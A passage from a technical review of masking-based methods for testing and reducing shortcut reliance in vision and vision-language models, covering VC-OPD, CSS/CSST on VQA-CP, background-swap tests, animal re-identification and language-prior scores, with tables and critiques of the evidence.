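Yu and colleagues report these gains over no masking as 3.17% and 6.25%, which are averages of relative improvements. The absolute gains are 1.4 and 2.9 points. The ablations vary the fill, the attention threshold and the size of the bonus, but they don't compare masking the chosen parts with masking an equal number of random ones, so the gain could come from greater sensitivity to the image in general. With DAPO, doubling the weight of the bonus lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 56.4%, and the model's outputs became unstable late in training. Keeping the smaller weight and adding a penalty on randomness in the outputs produced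 the 58.5% in the table.

VC-OPD removes the incentive to become fragile by measuring the drop on a different model. Feng (2026), in *VC-OPD*, has a small student model write an answer, which a larger teacher model scores token by token. The teacher scores it once with the original image and once with 60% of the patches missing. The difference for the token at position t is

Δ_t = log P_teacher(token | original image) − log P_teacher(token | masked image)

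Training gives more weight to tokens with a large Δ_t. Only the teacher's score with the original image determines whether the student should make a token more or less likely. The student can't increase Δ_t by reacting to masks, because the teacher doesn't change.

With a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, ordinary distillation averaged 46.6% on seven benchmarks and VC-OPD averaged 48.9%. Part of this gain came from an initial round of training on the teacher's answers. With that round but without the masked comparison, the average was 47.4%, so the comparison added about 1.5 points.

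Feng also checked Δ_t against human judgements of which tokens depended on the image. Of the 10% of tokens with the largest Δ_t, 52.1% were judged to depend on the image, compared with 11.6% when tokens were ranked randomly. However, a token can have a large Δ_t because it depends on the wrong part of the image. If the teacher uses the lake to recognise ducks, "duck" will have a large Δ_t and get extra weight in the student's training.

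Mask placement made little difference to VC-OPD. Masking random patches and masking visually prominent patches both gave 48.9%, and erasing random objects gave 47.9%. Replacing the masked image with an unrelated one gave 44.4%, worse than ordinary distillation. An unrelated image adds new evidence, so a change in the teacher's score no longer reflects only the evidence that was removed.

Other methods limit the reward in different ways. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) uses masking to find the tokens that depend on the evidence, then rewards attention to the image at those tokens, but only when the final answer is correct. *VisualFLIP* (2026) masks only the box that contains the evidence and keeps the bonus small enough that a wrong answer can't score higher than a correct one. It did slightly worse than ordinary GRPO on logic puzzles. The answers to those puzzles depend on a visible rule, such as a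 mirror axis or a sorting key, that a box around an object doesn't cover.

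## Word masking and region masking side by side in visual question answering

Most of the methods described so far mask either text or images, and they use different models and data, so their results can't show which kind of masking works better. Visual question answering (VQA) allows a direct comparison because every input contains both a question and an image.

*Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) introduced CSS, which masks either a word in the question or objects in the image, then trains the model to give the original answer a lower probability. *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced CSST, which improves the masks and adds a second loss. The models in both papers are small by current standards and choose each answer from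 a fixed list, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

### A test in which "2" stops working

VQA models of the time often guessed the answer from the question. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) describes models that overwhelmingly answered "2" to "how many" questions, regardless of how many objects the image showed, and "white" to questions about colour. Such guesses raise a model's score on an ordinary test, just as relying on "Spielberg" does.

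To penalise them, Agrawal and colleagues rearranged the VQA v2 data set into VQA-CP v2 (for "changing priors"). They grouped questions with the same opening words and answer, and put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to one group if both answers are "white", while a question about a black dog belongs to another. If the group for "how many" and "2" goes into the training set, "2" is almost never the right answer to such questions in the test set.

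A model that received only the question scored 43% on VQA v2 and 16% on VQA-CP v2. Even MCB, which won the 2016 VQA Challenge, fell from 59.7% to 36.3%.

### Masking the tie and masking the word "tie"

Suppose a training photograph shows a man in a green tie, and the question is "What color is the man's tie?" UpDn, the base model in most of the experiments, receives the question as a list of words and the photograph as a list of 36 detected objects, each with its own numerical features. For each training example, CSS picks the image route or the question route with equal probability.

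On the image route, the program works as follows:

1. It extracts the nouns from the question and answer, and keeps the detected objects whose category names are closest to them in meaning, such as "tie", "shirt" and "man".
2. It scores each of these objects by adding up the gradients of the probability of "green" with respect to the object's features.
3. It takes the exponential of each score and selects objects, highest first, until they account for more than 0.65 of the total.
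4. In the CSST version, it also selects any object whose box overlaps a selected box by at least 60% (shared area divided by combined area).
5. It removes the selected objects from the list.

If the tie, the shirt and the man score 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The tie's share is 7.39/11.11 = 0.665, so the program removes only the tie. Scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 would put the objects in the same order, but the tie's share would be only 0.367, so the program would remove the shirt too.

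Detectors often outline the same object several times, so without the overlap rule, a second copy of the tie could stay in the list. The rule doesn't catch every region that shows the tie, though. If the tie fills only 10% of the box around the man, the overlap is too small to remove that box, and its features may still show that he is wearing something green.

To mask a question, the program skips the opening words "what color", scores the other words in the same way, and replaces the highest-scoring one with [MASK]. If that word is "tie", the result is "What color is the man's [MASK]?" Masking one word worked better than masking several. Unlike BERT, UpDn was not trained on masked text beforehand, so it learns what [MASK] means only from these examples.

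Either mask should remove the evidence for "green", and the program uses the model, rather than a person, to check this. For the image mask, it gives the model the full question and only the selected objects. If the model answers "green" with a probability of 0.9 from the tie alone, CSST sets the target for "green" on the masked copy to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If the probability is only 0.2, the target is 0.8, on the assumption that the mask missed the evidence. For the question mask, the model receives the whole image and the question with only "what color" and "tie" visible.

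The original CSS dropped "green" from the correct answers if "green" was among the model's top predictions, and otherwise kept it unchanged. If "green" was the only correct answer, dropping it left every answer on the list with a target of zero.

This check depends on a model that may be biased. A model that predicts "green" from the question alone will do so whichever objects it receives, so a high probability doesn't prove that the program selected the tie. And a model that can't yet recognise ties will produce a high target for "green" even when the tie has been removed.

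### Words compared with objects

Combining the masks with LMH gave the highest accuracy. LMH trains UpDn alongside a simpler question-only model so that UpDn learns most from the questions the simpler model gets wrong. At test time, UpDn runs alone. The table gives accuracy on VQA-CP v2 in percent. "Other" questions have answers such as "green" or "surfing".

| Training | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
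|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMH without masking | 52.45 | 69.81 | 44.46 | 45.54 |
| Question words masked | 56.66 | 80.82 | 45.83 | 46.98 |
| Image objects masked | 58.23 | 80.53 | 52.48 | 48.13 |
| Both | 58.95 | 84.37 | 49.42 | 48.21 |
| Both, with CSST's improvements to CSS | 59.54 | 83.37 | 52.57 | 48.97 |
| Full CSST, with contrastive loss | 61.66 | 90.20 | 54.42 | 48.69 |

Masking objects scored 1.57 points higher than masking words, mostly because it did much better on counting questions. One plausible reason for the overall difference is that an object mask leaves the whole question visible, so the changed target directly penalises answering from the question alone, which is what VQA-CP tests for. A word mask leaves the whole image visible, so the changed target also penalises answers that the image suggests.

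The image procedure masks a varying number of objects and uses the correct answer to find candidates, while the question procedure masks exactly one word. The 1.57-point difference is therefore between these two procedures, not between image and text masking in general. Chen and colleagues also compared settings, such as how many words to mask, by test-set accuracy.

CSST's contrastive loss compares the model's outputs for different examples. For each original example, the program picks a "positive", which is another example with the same type of question and the same answer. It also assembles four "negatives": a copy of the positive with objects masked, a copy with a word masked, an example with the same type of question but a different answer, and a question paired with a random image. The loss is

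L = −log[e^(s₊) / (e^(s₊) + Σᵢ e^(sᵢ))]

where s₊ is the similarity between the model's answer scores for the original and for the positive, and sᵢ is the similarity between its scores for the original and for negative i. If s₊ is 0.9 and all four negatives have a similarity of 0.5, the loss is 1.30. It falls to 1.03 if the negatives' similarity drops to 0.1.

Masking mattered little to the contrastive loss. Accuracy was 59.54% without the loss, 60.74% with the loss using only the two randomly composed negatives, and 61.13% using only the two masked negatives. All three models also trained on masked copies in the ordinary way, so the comparison tests only the extra loss. Chen and colleagues used a single random seed, and the 0.39-point gap between the two kinds of negatives could easily be chance. On "other" questions, both kinds gave 48.06%, lower than without the loss.

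### Other base models and another data set

The gains were much less consistent on other base models. PoE and RUBi, like LMH, use a question-only model during training. The table gives accuracy on VQA-CP v2 in percent.

| Base model | Questions | No masking | Words | Objects | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | All | 39.68 | 40.05 | 40.98 | 41.16 |
| UpDn | Other | 45.91 | 46.56 | 46.86 | 47.48 |
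| PoE | All | 39.86 | 40.73 | 49.65 | 48.32 |
| PoE | Other | 46.25 | 47.28 | 45.50 | 46.20 |
| RUBi | All | 45.23 | 46.31 | 46.00 | 46.67 |
| RUBi | Other | 44.11 | 43.95 | 46.95 | 45.13 |

Masking added at most 1.5 points to plain UpDn. A different contrastive loss, which uses only the probability of the correct answer, raised UpDn to 56.55%, a much larger gain than the changed targets produced.

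On RUBi, masking words did slightly better overall than masking objects, although masking objects did three points better on "other" questions. On PoE, masking objects raised overall accuracy by almost ten points but lowered it on "other" questions. Nearly all the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 41.96% to 74.98%.

Chen and colleagues also used GQA-OOD, a data set with a separate accuracy score for questions whose answers are rare for that type of question. A model that relies on common answers should do badly on these questions. The table shows the percentage of them answered correctly with CSST's improved masks.

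| Base model | No masking | Words | Objects | Both | Full CSST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 42.90 | 43.37 | 43.56 | 44.40 | 44.21 |
| RUBi | 43.37 | 43.18 | 41.86 | 42.90 | 43.18 |
| LMH | 40.73 | 41.20 | 41.02 | 41.20 | 42.90 |

Masking improved UpDn's score slightly, lowered RUBi's and raised LMH's by less than half a percentage point. LMH scored 42.90% with full CSST, the same as UpDn on its own, and 44.31% with the other contrastive loss. Masking objects worked better than masking words on VQA-CP, but not consistently here.

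The methods also reduced accuracy on ordinary data. When the researchers retrained the models on VQA v2, UpDn scored 63.48%, LMH 61.64% and LMH with CSS 59.91%. Full CSST brought accuracy back up to 62.37%, still below UpDn.

### A benchmark that rewards reversed guesses

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that VQA-CP has fallen to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Each group of questions goes entirely into either the training set or the test set, so answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test, and the reverse. A model can therefore raise its score by avoiding common training answers, without using the image any better.

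They demonstrated this with a program that ignores the image and uses only the question's opening words. It guesses at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to how often each answer occurred in training. If "yes" was the answer to 800 training questions of some type and "no" to 200, the weights are 1/800 and 1/200, so the program guesses "no" 80% of the time. It scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, better than any published method they listed. On "other" questions, which have too many possible answers to guess from, it scored 0.02%.

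In another experiment, researchers discarded an ordinary trained model's top answer to every question. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 42.98% to 82.44%, while accuracy on "other" questions fell by half.

Teney and colleagues identify two practices that hide the problem. VQA-CP has no validation set, so researchers often choose their settings using the test set. Researchers also measure accuracy on ordinary data only after retraining on VQA v2, where the answers are more evenly balanced and reversed guessing has less effect.

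One of the paper's baselines shows that retraining can hide much of a method's loss of accuracy on ordinary data. The baseline pairs each question with a random image and lowers the probability of the original answer, which resembles CSS with the entire image masked. A strong version reached 55.37% on VQA-CP. On questions held out from the VQA-CP training set, it scored 54.24%, compared with 64.73% for the ordinary model. After retraining on VQA v2, the gap shrank to less than three points (57.24% and 59.93%). CSS may therefore reduce accuracy on ordinary data by more than the VQA v2 scores suggest.

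Teney and colleagues recommend judging methods by "other" questions, which are much harder to answer by reversed guessing. On these questions, masking both words and objects improved LMH by 2.67 points, compared with 6.50 overall. Based on the LMH scores in the table, yes/no questions make up roughly 30% of the test set and account for about two-thirds of the overall gain. The contrastive loss, which added 2.12 points overall, slightly lowered accuracy on "other" questions.

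### Whether the mask has to cover the right object

If CSS works by teaching the model to use the tie, masking an irrelevant object should help much less. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran this kind of check on two related methods, HINT and SCR. Both add a loss that makes the model's answer more sensitive to regions that people consider relevant, and neither masks anything. The researchers replaced the relevance scores with their opposites, so that the loss favoured irrelevant regions, and then with random numbers.

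| Regions favoured in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random | 48.1 | 49.1 |

The table gives percentage accuracy on VQA-CP v2. UpDn scored 40.1% without either method, so irrelevant regions produced the full gain. Shrestha and colleagues attribute this to regularisation, in which the extra loss keeps the model from fitting the training data so closely and makes it forget some of the common answers. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and to 75.9% with SCR, even when the regions were relevant.

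They then tried a penalty that uses no information about regions and pushes the probability of every answer towards zero. It reached 48.9% when applied to a fixed 1% of the training examples. The original CSS gives a masked copy the same zero target after dropping its only correct answer, so the gain from CSS may come from the target and not the mask.

In *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested CSS, which Shrestha and colleagues had not done. They used people's relevance scores in the object version of CSS, then repeated the test with the scores inverted. They also removed the masks. In that version, after each ordinary training step, the model trained again on the same unmasked example with its own top answers deleted from the target. The table gives accuracy in percent, and all the methods build on LMH.

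| Training | VQA-CP v2 | "Other" questions | VQA v2 | Grounding gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMH | 52.73 | 47.79 | 56.35 | 10.60 |
| CSS, words and objects | 58.11 | 48.14 | 53.15 | 8.81 |
| CSS, relevant objects | 57.91 | 47.83 | 53.94 | 11.44 |
| CSS, irrelevant objects | 58.05 | 47.23 | 54.39 | 6.45 |
| Changed targets, no masks | 58.12 | 48.01 | 43.29 | 8.69 |

The gain on VQA-CP did not require the right mask, or even any mask. The advantage over LMH on "other" questions also nearly disappeared, because LMH scored higher in these runs than in those of Chen and colleagues.

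The masks did make a difference elsewhere. Without them, accuracy on VQA v2 fell to 43.29%, about ten points lower than with CSS, understandably, since the model was being taught both to give and to avoid the same answer to the same input. The grounding gap, which measures how much more often the model attends to the relevant regions when it answers correctly than when it answers wrongly, was also larger with relevant masks than with irrelevant ones. But compared with LMH, relevant masks widened the gap by less than a point, and full CSS narrowed it.

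A later paper, *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024), argues that such experiments underestimate what grounding can do because the "relevant" regions are often wrong. In the GQA data set, a program that matched regions by position marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, but only 2.6 when it matched them by meaning. If over half of the objects marked relevant are irrelevant, comparing them with other regions will tend to show little difference. This could partly explain the results for HINT and SCR, but it can't explain why changing the targets without any mask worked as well as CSS.

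### Evidence that the model uses objects and words differently

Chen and colleagues offer evidence beyond accuracy that CSST changes what the model relies on. They acknowledge the criticism of yes/no and number questions and report three other measures for LMH, all in percent.

| Training | Relevance of top object | Sensitivity to a missing noun | Four rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMH without masking | 17.81 | 40.26 | 29.11 |
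| Words masked | not reported | 55.76 | 32.60 |
| Objects masked | 18.14 | not reported | not reported |
| Both | 16.54 | 54.28 | 29.98 |
| Both, with CSST's improvements to CSS | 18.81 | 51.87 | 32.29 |
| Full CSST | 19.54 | 58.45 | 39.24 |

The first measure finds the object that most influenced each correct answer and compares its category name with the nouns in the question and answer. The original CSS scored below LMH on this measure, although it answered more questions correctly. In the 2020 paper, CSS raised the score from 29.67 to 33.43 on a version of the measure that also counted wrong answers. The measure also favours CSS, because CSS uses the same similarity between names to choose which objects it may mask.

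Sensitivity to a missing noun is the share of test questions that the model answers correctly and for which masking the first noun makes the correct answer less probable. More accurate models score higher on this measure, but the rise from 40.26% to 55.76% after training on masked words is too large for accuracy alone to explain. A bigger concern is that this training teaches the model to lower the probability of its original answer when a word is masked, so it may be reacting to the mask and not to the loss of the noun.

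The last column measures how consistently the model correctly answers four wordings of the same question. These questions contain no masks, so the improvement from 29.11% to 39.24% is the most convincing of the three. However, the researchers split the questions the same way as in VQA-CP, so a model that consistently avoids common training answers would also score well.

Chen and colleagues also found that CSST did worse than LMH on six of 65 question types. Questions beginning "how many people are" had the second-largest drop, from 47.45% to 42.91%. The program also sometimes chose irrelevant objects to mask, such as a traffic sign.

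### From small classifiers to current models

Better pretrained features removed much of the benefit of masking. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment using features from LXMERT, an early model pretrained on images and text together. Adding masked copies raised LMH's accuracy on VQA-CP from 59.66% to 63.63%, and full CSST raised it to 65.71%. On "other" questions, though, LMH scored 52.99% alone, 53.00% with masked copies and 53.48% with full CSST. Masked copies also barely changed the sensitivity to a missing noun, which went from 55.42% to 55.44%.

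Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, tested debiasing methods on nine test sets, each for a different shortcut, and reached a similar conclusion. One shortcut is to answer "green" when the question mentions grass, and another is to rely on an object in the image. UpDn, which has no debiasing, averaged 46.80% across the nine sets, slightly better than the 45.85% of LMH, the debiasing method behind the best CSS results. LXMERT, also without debiasing, averaged 53.70% and beat both on every set. Si and colleagues did not test CSS itself, but their results suggest that a gain against one shortcut need not extend to others, while better pretraining helps against many.

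None of these experiments included current vision-language models, which learn from far more data than LXMERT did and write free-form answers. The advantage of masking objects over masking words is therefore a poor guide to how those models would respond. The control experiments are more useful because they apply to any method that hides evidence and changes the target. One control hides irrelevant content instead of evidence, as *Evidence-RL* does with its control regions, and another changes the target without hiding anything. Answering from the question alone also remains a concern, and researchers now test for it by withholding the image.

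## Masked inputs as tests of what a model relies on

Masking can also test a trained model without retraining it. A researcher who suspects that a bird classifier relies on the lake behind a duck can hide the lake and measure how far accuracy falls, then hide the duck instead and measure again. The results are easy to misread because accuracy can fall even when the mask hides no useful evidence, and an answer can stay the same after the evidence for it has weakened.

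### Three views of the same input

The basic design is to score one model on the same test inputs in three forms: the full input, only the content that determines the label, and only the irrelevant content. The table gives invented accuracies, in percent, for a model that classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds, where guessing would score 50. For the background-only photographs, accuracy is how often the model's prediction matches the original label, even though the bird that justified the label is masked.

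| Full photograph | Bird alone | Background alone | What the scores support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95 | 50 | The bird is enough, and the model finds no cue in the background |
| 95 | 95 | 95 | Either is enough, so the scores can't show which one the model uses when both are visible |
| 95 | 60 | 95 | The model probably relies on the background, unless cut-out birds confuse it |
| 95 | 60 | 55 | The model needs both together, or both kinds of masked image confuse it |

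A high score on the background alone shows that a cue is available and that the model can use it, but not that the model uses it on full photographs. Two different classifiers could produce the second row. One uses the bird whenever a bird is visible and the background otherwise. The other uses the background whenever there is one, and uses the bird only when a flat fill surrounds it. On photographs of ducks on grass, the first classifier would still get 95% right, while the second would get nearly all of them wrong.

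The equivalent in text is "This Spielberg film was dreadful", which tests whether the name can outweigh the opinion.

It also matters whether the researcher tests an existing model or trains a new one on the masked inputs. Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers on reviews with the decisive passages removed and showed that the remaining text carried information about the label, but a classifier trained on whole reviews might still ignore that information.

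### Swapped backgrounds in ImageNet-9

*Noise or Signal* (2020) introduced ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes, which made this kind of test common for images. The paper found that classifiers could often identify the class from the background alone. It also tested whether they used the background when the object was visible, by pasting objects onto new backgrounds. In the MIXED-SAME images, the background comes from another photograph of the same class. In the MIXED-RAND images, it comes from a randomly chosen class and so gives no information about the label.

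The background gap is a model's accuracy on MIXED-SAME minus its accuracy on MIXED-RAND. Suppose a model scores 95% on the original photographs, 88% on MIXED-SAME and 73% on MIXED-RAND. Its background gap is 15 points. Comparing MIXED-RAND with the originals would give 22 points, but that includes the 7 points lost on MIXED-SAME, where the new background still fits the class. Those 7 points probably come from the cutting and pasting.

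### Recognising individual animals

Ecologists use models to match photographs of the same animal. Given a photograph of one tiger, the model ranks a gallery of other photographs by similarity, and the usual score is how often the top-ranked photograph shows the same tiger. *CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification* (Upadhyay, Algasov and colleagues, 2026) repeats such tests with the animal alone and with a "shortcut" view, in which a flat colour covers the animal. For species that people recognise by their markings, it also tests a plain silhouette and uses the higher of the two shortcut scores.

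They summarise the results in two numbers. With R as the score for each view and R_rand as the score of a random ranking, these are

CFR = min(R_full − R_rand, R_animal − R_rand) / (1 − R_rand)

SSI = (R_shortcut − R_rand) / (R_full − R_rand)

with negative differences set to 0 and SSI capped at 1. CFR is high only if the model does well both on full photographs and on the animal alone. SSI is the share of the full-photograph performance that the shortcut view can reproduce. For the model MiewID on Saimaa seals, R_rand is 0.7%, so CFR is (33.0 − 0.7)/99.3, or about 32.5%, and SSI is (31.3 − 0.7)/(43.9 − 0.7), or about 71%. The table gives percentages for two models made for this task.

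| Animals | Model | Full | Animal alone | Shortcut view | CFR | SSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras | MegaDescriptor | 99.9 | 99.9 | 4.2 | 99.9 | 1.2 |
| Tigers | MiewID | 94.1 | 91.0 | 86.0 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Saimaa seals | MiewID | 43.9 | 33.0 | 31.3 | 32.5 | 70.9 |
| Nyala antelopes | MegaDescriptor | 77.2 | 46.0 | 9.5 | 45.6 | 11.5 |
| Humpback whales | MiewID | 88.8 | 83.6 | 72.1 | 83.6 | 81.2 |
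| Humpback whales | MegaDescriptor | 88.2 | 84.8 | 28.4 | 84.8 | 32.2 |

The zebra result is the easiest to interpret, since the model relies on the zebra and gets almost no useful information from the rest of the image. The tiger result fits either of the two classifiers described above. Upadhyay and colleagues therefore treat a high SSI as a property of the test photographs, not a failure of the model. Their results with DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, support this reading. On photographs of Czech lynxes, DINOv3 matched 68.1% from the full image, 55.7% from the lynx and 56.6% from the shortcut view. A model can match backgrounds without having learned that they identify animals, because pictures taken in the same place look alike.

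The whale results are also doubtful because covering the tail with a flat colour leaves its outline visible. People identify humpbacks partly by that outline, so Upadhyay and colleagues don't count it as a shortcut for this species. MiewID's 72.1% may therefore come partly from legitimate evidence, and its higher SSI does not prove that it relies more on the sea than MegaDescriptor does.

These tests depend on accurate masks. SAM3, a segmentation model, drew the masks from short descriptions such as the species name, and the researchers compared 400 of them with hand-drawn outlines. The median overlap was 98.2%, and 95.1% of these masks overlapped by more than 90%. The full collection has masks for 457,238 of 484,674 eligible images. Many of the rejected masks came from pictures with hidden animals, several animals or confusing backgrounds, so the results apply mainly to clearer pictures.

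The antelope scores fall sharply in both masked views, which may be because an antelope on a flat background is too unfamiliar to the model. To test this explanation more generally, Upadhyay and colleagues trained four versions of MegaDescriptor on the same 22 data sets. They trained one on full photographs only and showed the others the animal alone 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Of 34 data sets, seven had a low CFR and a high SSI when the model was trained on full photographs only. The number was also seven with 25% masking, but fell to four with 50% and three with 75%. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs explain part of the poor performance on animals alone.

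That conclusion goes slightly too far, because training on animals alone makes the masked images familiar and also teaches the model to rely less on backgrounds. Some data sets left the low-CFR, high-SSI group only because their SSI fell, while performance on the animal alone stayed poor. Training with randomly placed masks would have been a cleaner test, since it would make flat patches familiar without consistently removing the background.

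### Removing one patch at a time

Hiding the whole background changes most of the image. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* instead removes one of the 196 patch tokens at a time and measures how much the model's confidence in the correct class drops:

Δ_k = p(all tokens) − p(all tokens except k)

It then compares the tokens inside a box around the object with those outside. A-TSI is the average drop in confidence outside the box divided by the average drop inside, and M-TSI is the largest drop outside divided by the largest inside. Suppose that removing a duck's tokens lowers confidence by 0.02 on average and by at most 0.06. Removing tokens outside the box lowers it by only 0.005 on average, but by 0.09 for a token that covers a watermark. A-TSI is 0.25, which suggests that the model relies mostly on the duck, while M-TSI is 1.5 because of the watermark.

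The tests used ImageNet photographs and three transformers with the same architecture but different training. On images that all three classified correctly, M-TSI averaged 0.64 for the model trained on labels, 0.35 for DINO (an earlier relative of DINOv3) and 0.68 for MAE, which learned by reconstructing missing patches. So the training method seems to affect how strongly a model reacts to content outside the box. The classes with the highest averages, up to about 5, were space bars, ping-pong balls and hockey pucks.

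*Token-Based Detection* takes the high M-TSI scores for small objects as evidence that models infer them from context. Models probably do this to some extent, but small objects would score higher even if models did not, because more tokens lie outside their boxes. If a box covered 20 of the 196 tokens and the drops were random noise, the largest drop would fall outside the box 90% of the time (176/196). A fair comparison would draw equal numbers of tokens from inside and outside the box.

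The method can instead underestimate reliance on large backgrounds. Removing one patch of lake leaves the rest visible, so confidence may hardly change even if the classifier relies on water. A low index is therefore weak evidence that the background doesn't matter. The method suits small, isolated cues better. It detected watermarks in ImageNet and, in some mammograms, chest fat outside the breast that influenced models trained to classify breast masses.

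### Vision-language models with part of the image missing

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) randomly deleted three-quarters of the image tokens and tested a small Qwen3 model and LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Both models' accuracy fell by only about 3%. The researchers point out, though, that the image encoder had already mixed information between patches, so the remaining tokens could still contain information about the missing ones.

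Blacking out parts of the photograph itself lowered accuracy much more. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy fell from 95% to 77% and LLaVA's from 94% to 76% when three-quarters of the image was black. Across seven models, accuracy was 94–98% on the original images, 76–81% with three-quarters black, 54–75% when noise made up three-quarters of the mixture, and 50–57% with no image.

These losses look larger when measured against chance, although Lan and colleagues consider them small for such severe damage. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 96% on full images and 50% without them. It scored 81% on the mostly black images, losing about a third of its advantage over guessing, and 60% with heavy noise, losing over three-quarters. Accuracy also should not fall in proportion to the hidden area, since a quarter of a photograph is often enough to show that it contains a bus.

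A more specific test hides the object named in the question. The next table covers only POPE questions for which the right answer was "yes". It shows the percentage of these questions to which each model still answered "yes" after the researchers blacked out the object's exact shape, blacked out a box around it, or used an image generator to replace it with something else.

| Model | Original | Shape black | Box black | Object replaced |
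|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Molmo-7B | 94 | 67 | 46 | not reported |

The high rates in the "shape black" column do not prove that the models ignored the object. A blacked-out baseball glove at the end of a player's arm still looks like a glove, and covering its outline with a box lowered the rate for every model. Even when a box hides the glove, "yes" may be a sensible guess if the rest of the picture shows a baseball game. Replacing the object is the strongest of the three tests because it gives the model positive evidence for "no". LLaVA still answered "yes" 63% of the time, which is hard to explain unless it relied partly on the scene or the question.

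An unchanged answer can also hide a large change in the model's confidence. Lan and colleagues measured this with the decision margin,

log p(yes) − log p(no).

If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.98 to 0.60, the model still answers "yes", but the margin drops from 3.89 to 0.41. In the tests, all three ways of hiding or replacing the object lowered the margins, even when the answers stayed the same, so the models did use the object. The margins generally remained higher than with no image, so the rest of the scene also supported "yes".

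### How the answer format affects the result

A yes-or-no question forces the model to choose even when it has no evidence, so Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as a third option. When the image was heavily mixed with noise, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" 81% of the time and Gemma-3-12B 78%. When three-quarters of the image was black, they chose it only 5% and 9% of the time, and they never chose it when there was no image. LLaVA did not choose it under any condition. How often a model answers "unknown" evidently depends on how the evidence was removed, and it isn't a reliable measure of how much evidence remains.

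Lan and colleagues also asked the models an open-ended question about which objects were in the image. Across 117 examples, the median rank of the target object among the possible next tokens was 85, and it fell to 458 when another object replaced the target. They interpreted the low rank on the original images as a sign that the models represent the object only weakly. But an open-ended answer can begin with an article or another object in the scene, so a model could recognise the target and still give it a low rank. The fall after the replacement is more informative because the question is the same in both cases.

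Multiple-choice options can give away answers that the image was supposed to supply. In *CHIMERA*, Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested 15 open models on questions about Wikipedia diagrams. On questions about recognising items in a diagram, some models scored about as well without the diagram as with it. Chi and colleagues had already removed questions that were answerable without the image, so such filtering doesn't guarantee that every model will need it. Human reviewers also disagreed about whether the questions needed the image. The share of diagrams for which all the questions required it ranged from 78.7% to 100%, depending on the reviewer.

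A score without images should be compared with the best constant answer as well as with random guessing. If the right answer to 57% of a set of yes-or-no questions is "no", a model that always says "no" scores 57% without using the image or understanding the question. If a multiple-choice test lists five numbers in order and the right one is always in the middle, a model can score 100% by always choosing the third option. Shuffling the options removes that cue, and an open-ended version of the test shows whether the model can produce the number without seeing any options.

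### Measuring how strongly the question pulls the answer

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues try to measure reliance on the question for each individual answer. Their score, language prior bias (LPB), starts from the answer probabilities that a model gives when it receives only the question, p_text. For any set S of visible question and image tokens, they define

v(S) = D_KL(p_text ‖ p_none) − D_KL(p_text ‖ p_S)

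where p_S is the model's answer distribution with only those tokens visible and p_none is the distribution with none of them. A positive v(S) means that the tokens move the model towards the answer it would give without the image.

They divide this effect among the tokens using Shapley values. A token's Shapley value is the average change in v when that token joins the others, taken over every order in which the tokens could be added. To simplify, treat the question as one unit and the image as another, and suppose that v is 1.0 for the question alone, −0.2 for the image alone and 0.4 for both. The question adds 1.0 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its value is 0.8. The image adds −0.2 or −0.6, so its value is −0.4. With φ_text and φ_image as the average values per token,

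LPB = φ_text − [ln(1 + e^(−φ_image)) − ln 2]

which gives 0.8 − 0.22 = 0.58 in this example. A strongly negative value for the image lowers the score, because the image is then pulling the model away from its text-only answer.

The main test used VLind-Bench-LP, in which a picture contradicts common sense and the model has to judge a statement by the picture. The researchers sorted 7,578 answers from nine models into ten groups by LPB. Accuracy was 96% in the group with the lowest LPB and 15% in the group with the highest. LPB distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.835.

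Much of that success comes from the choice of test. On these questions, the text-only answer is usually wrong, so an answer close to it will usually be wrong too. On more ordinary questions, the AUC for Qwen3-VL-8B was only 0.631 for POPE and 0.640 for a yes-or-no part of VQA v2. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues warn that a high LPB can be appropriate when a question doesn't need the image, such as one about the colour associated with stop signs. They shrank most images to at most 160 pixels on the longer side, which may have removed details that a model would normally use.

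Training results give better evidence that the score measures something useful. Adding LPB to the training loss raised accuracy on VLind-Bench-LP for seven of eight models, by an average of 4.5 points over the same training without it. In another experiment, a search for instructions that lowered the score corrected 30.2% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers. But with only two options, any change to a wrong answer corrects it, so the search would be useful only if it also left most right answers unchanged.

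### Six ways to remove the image

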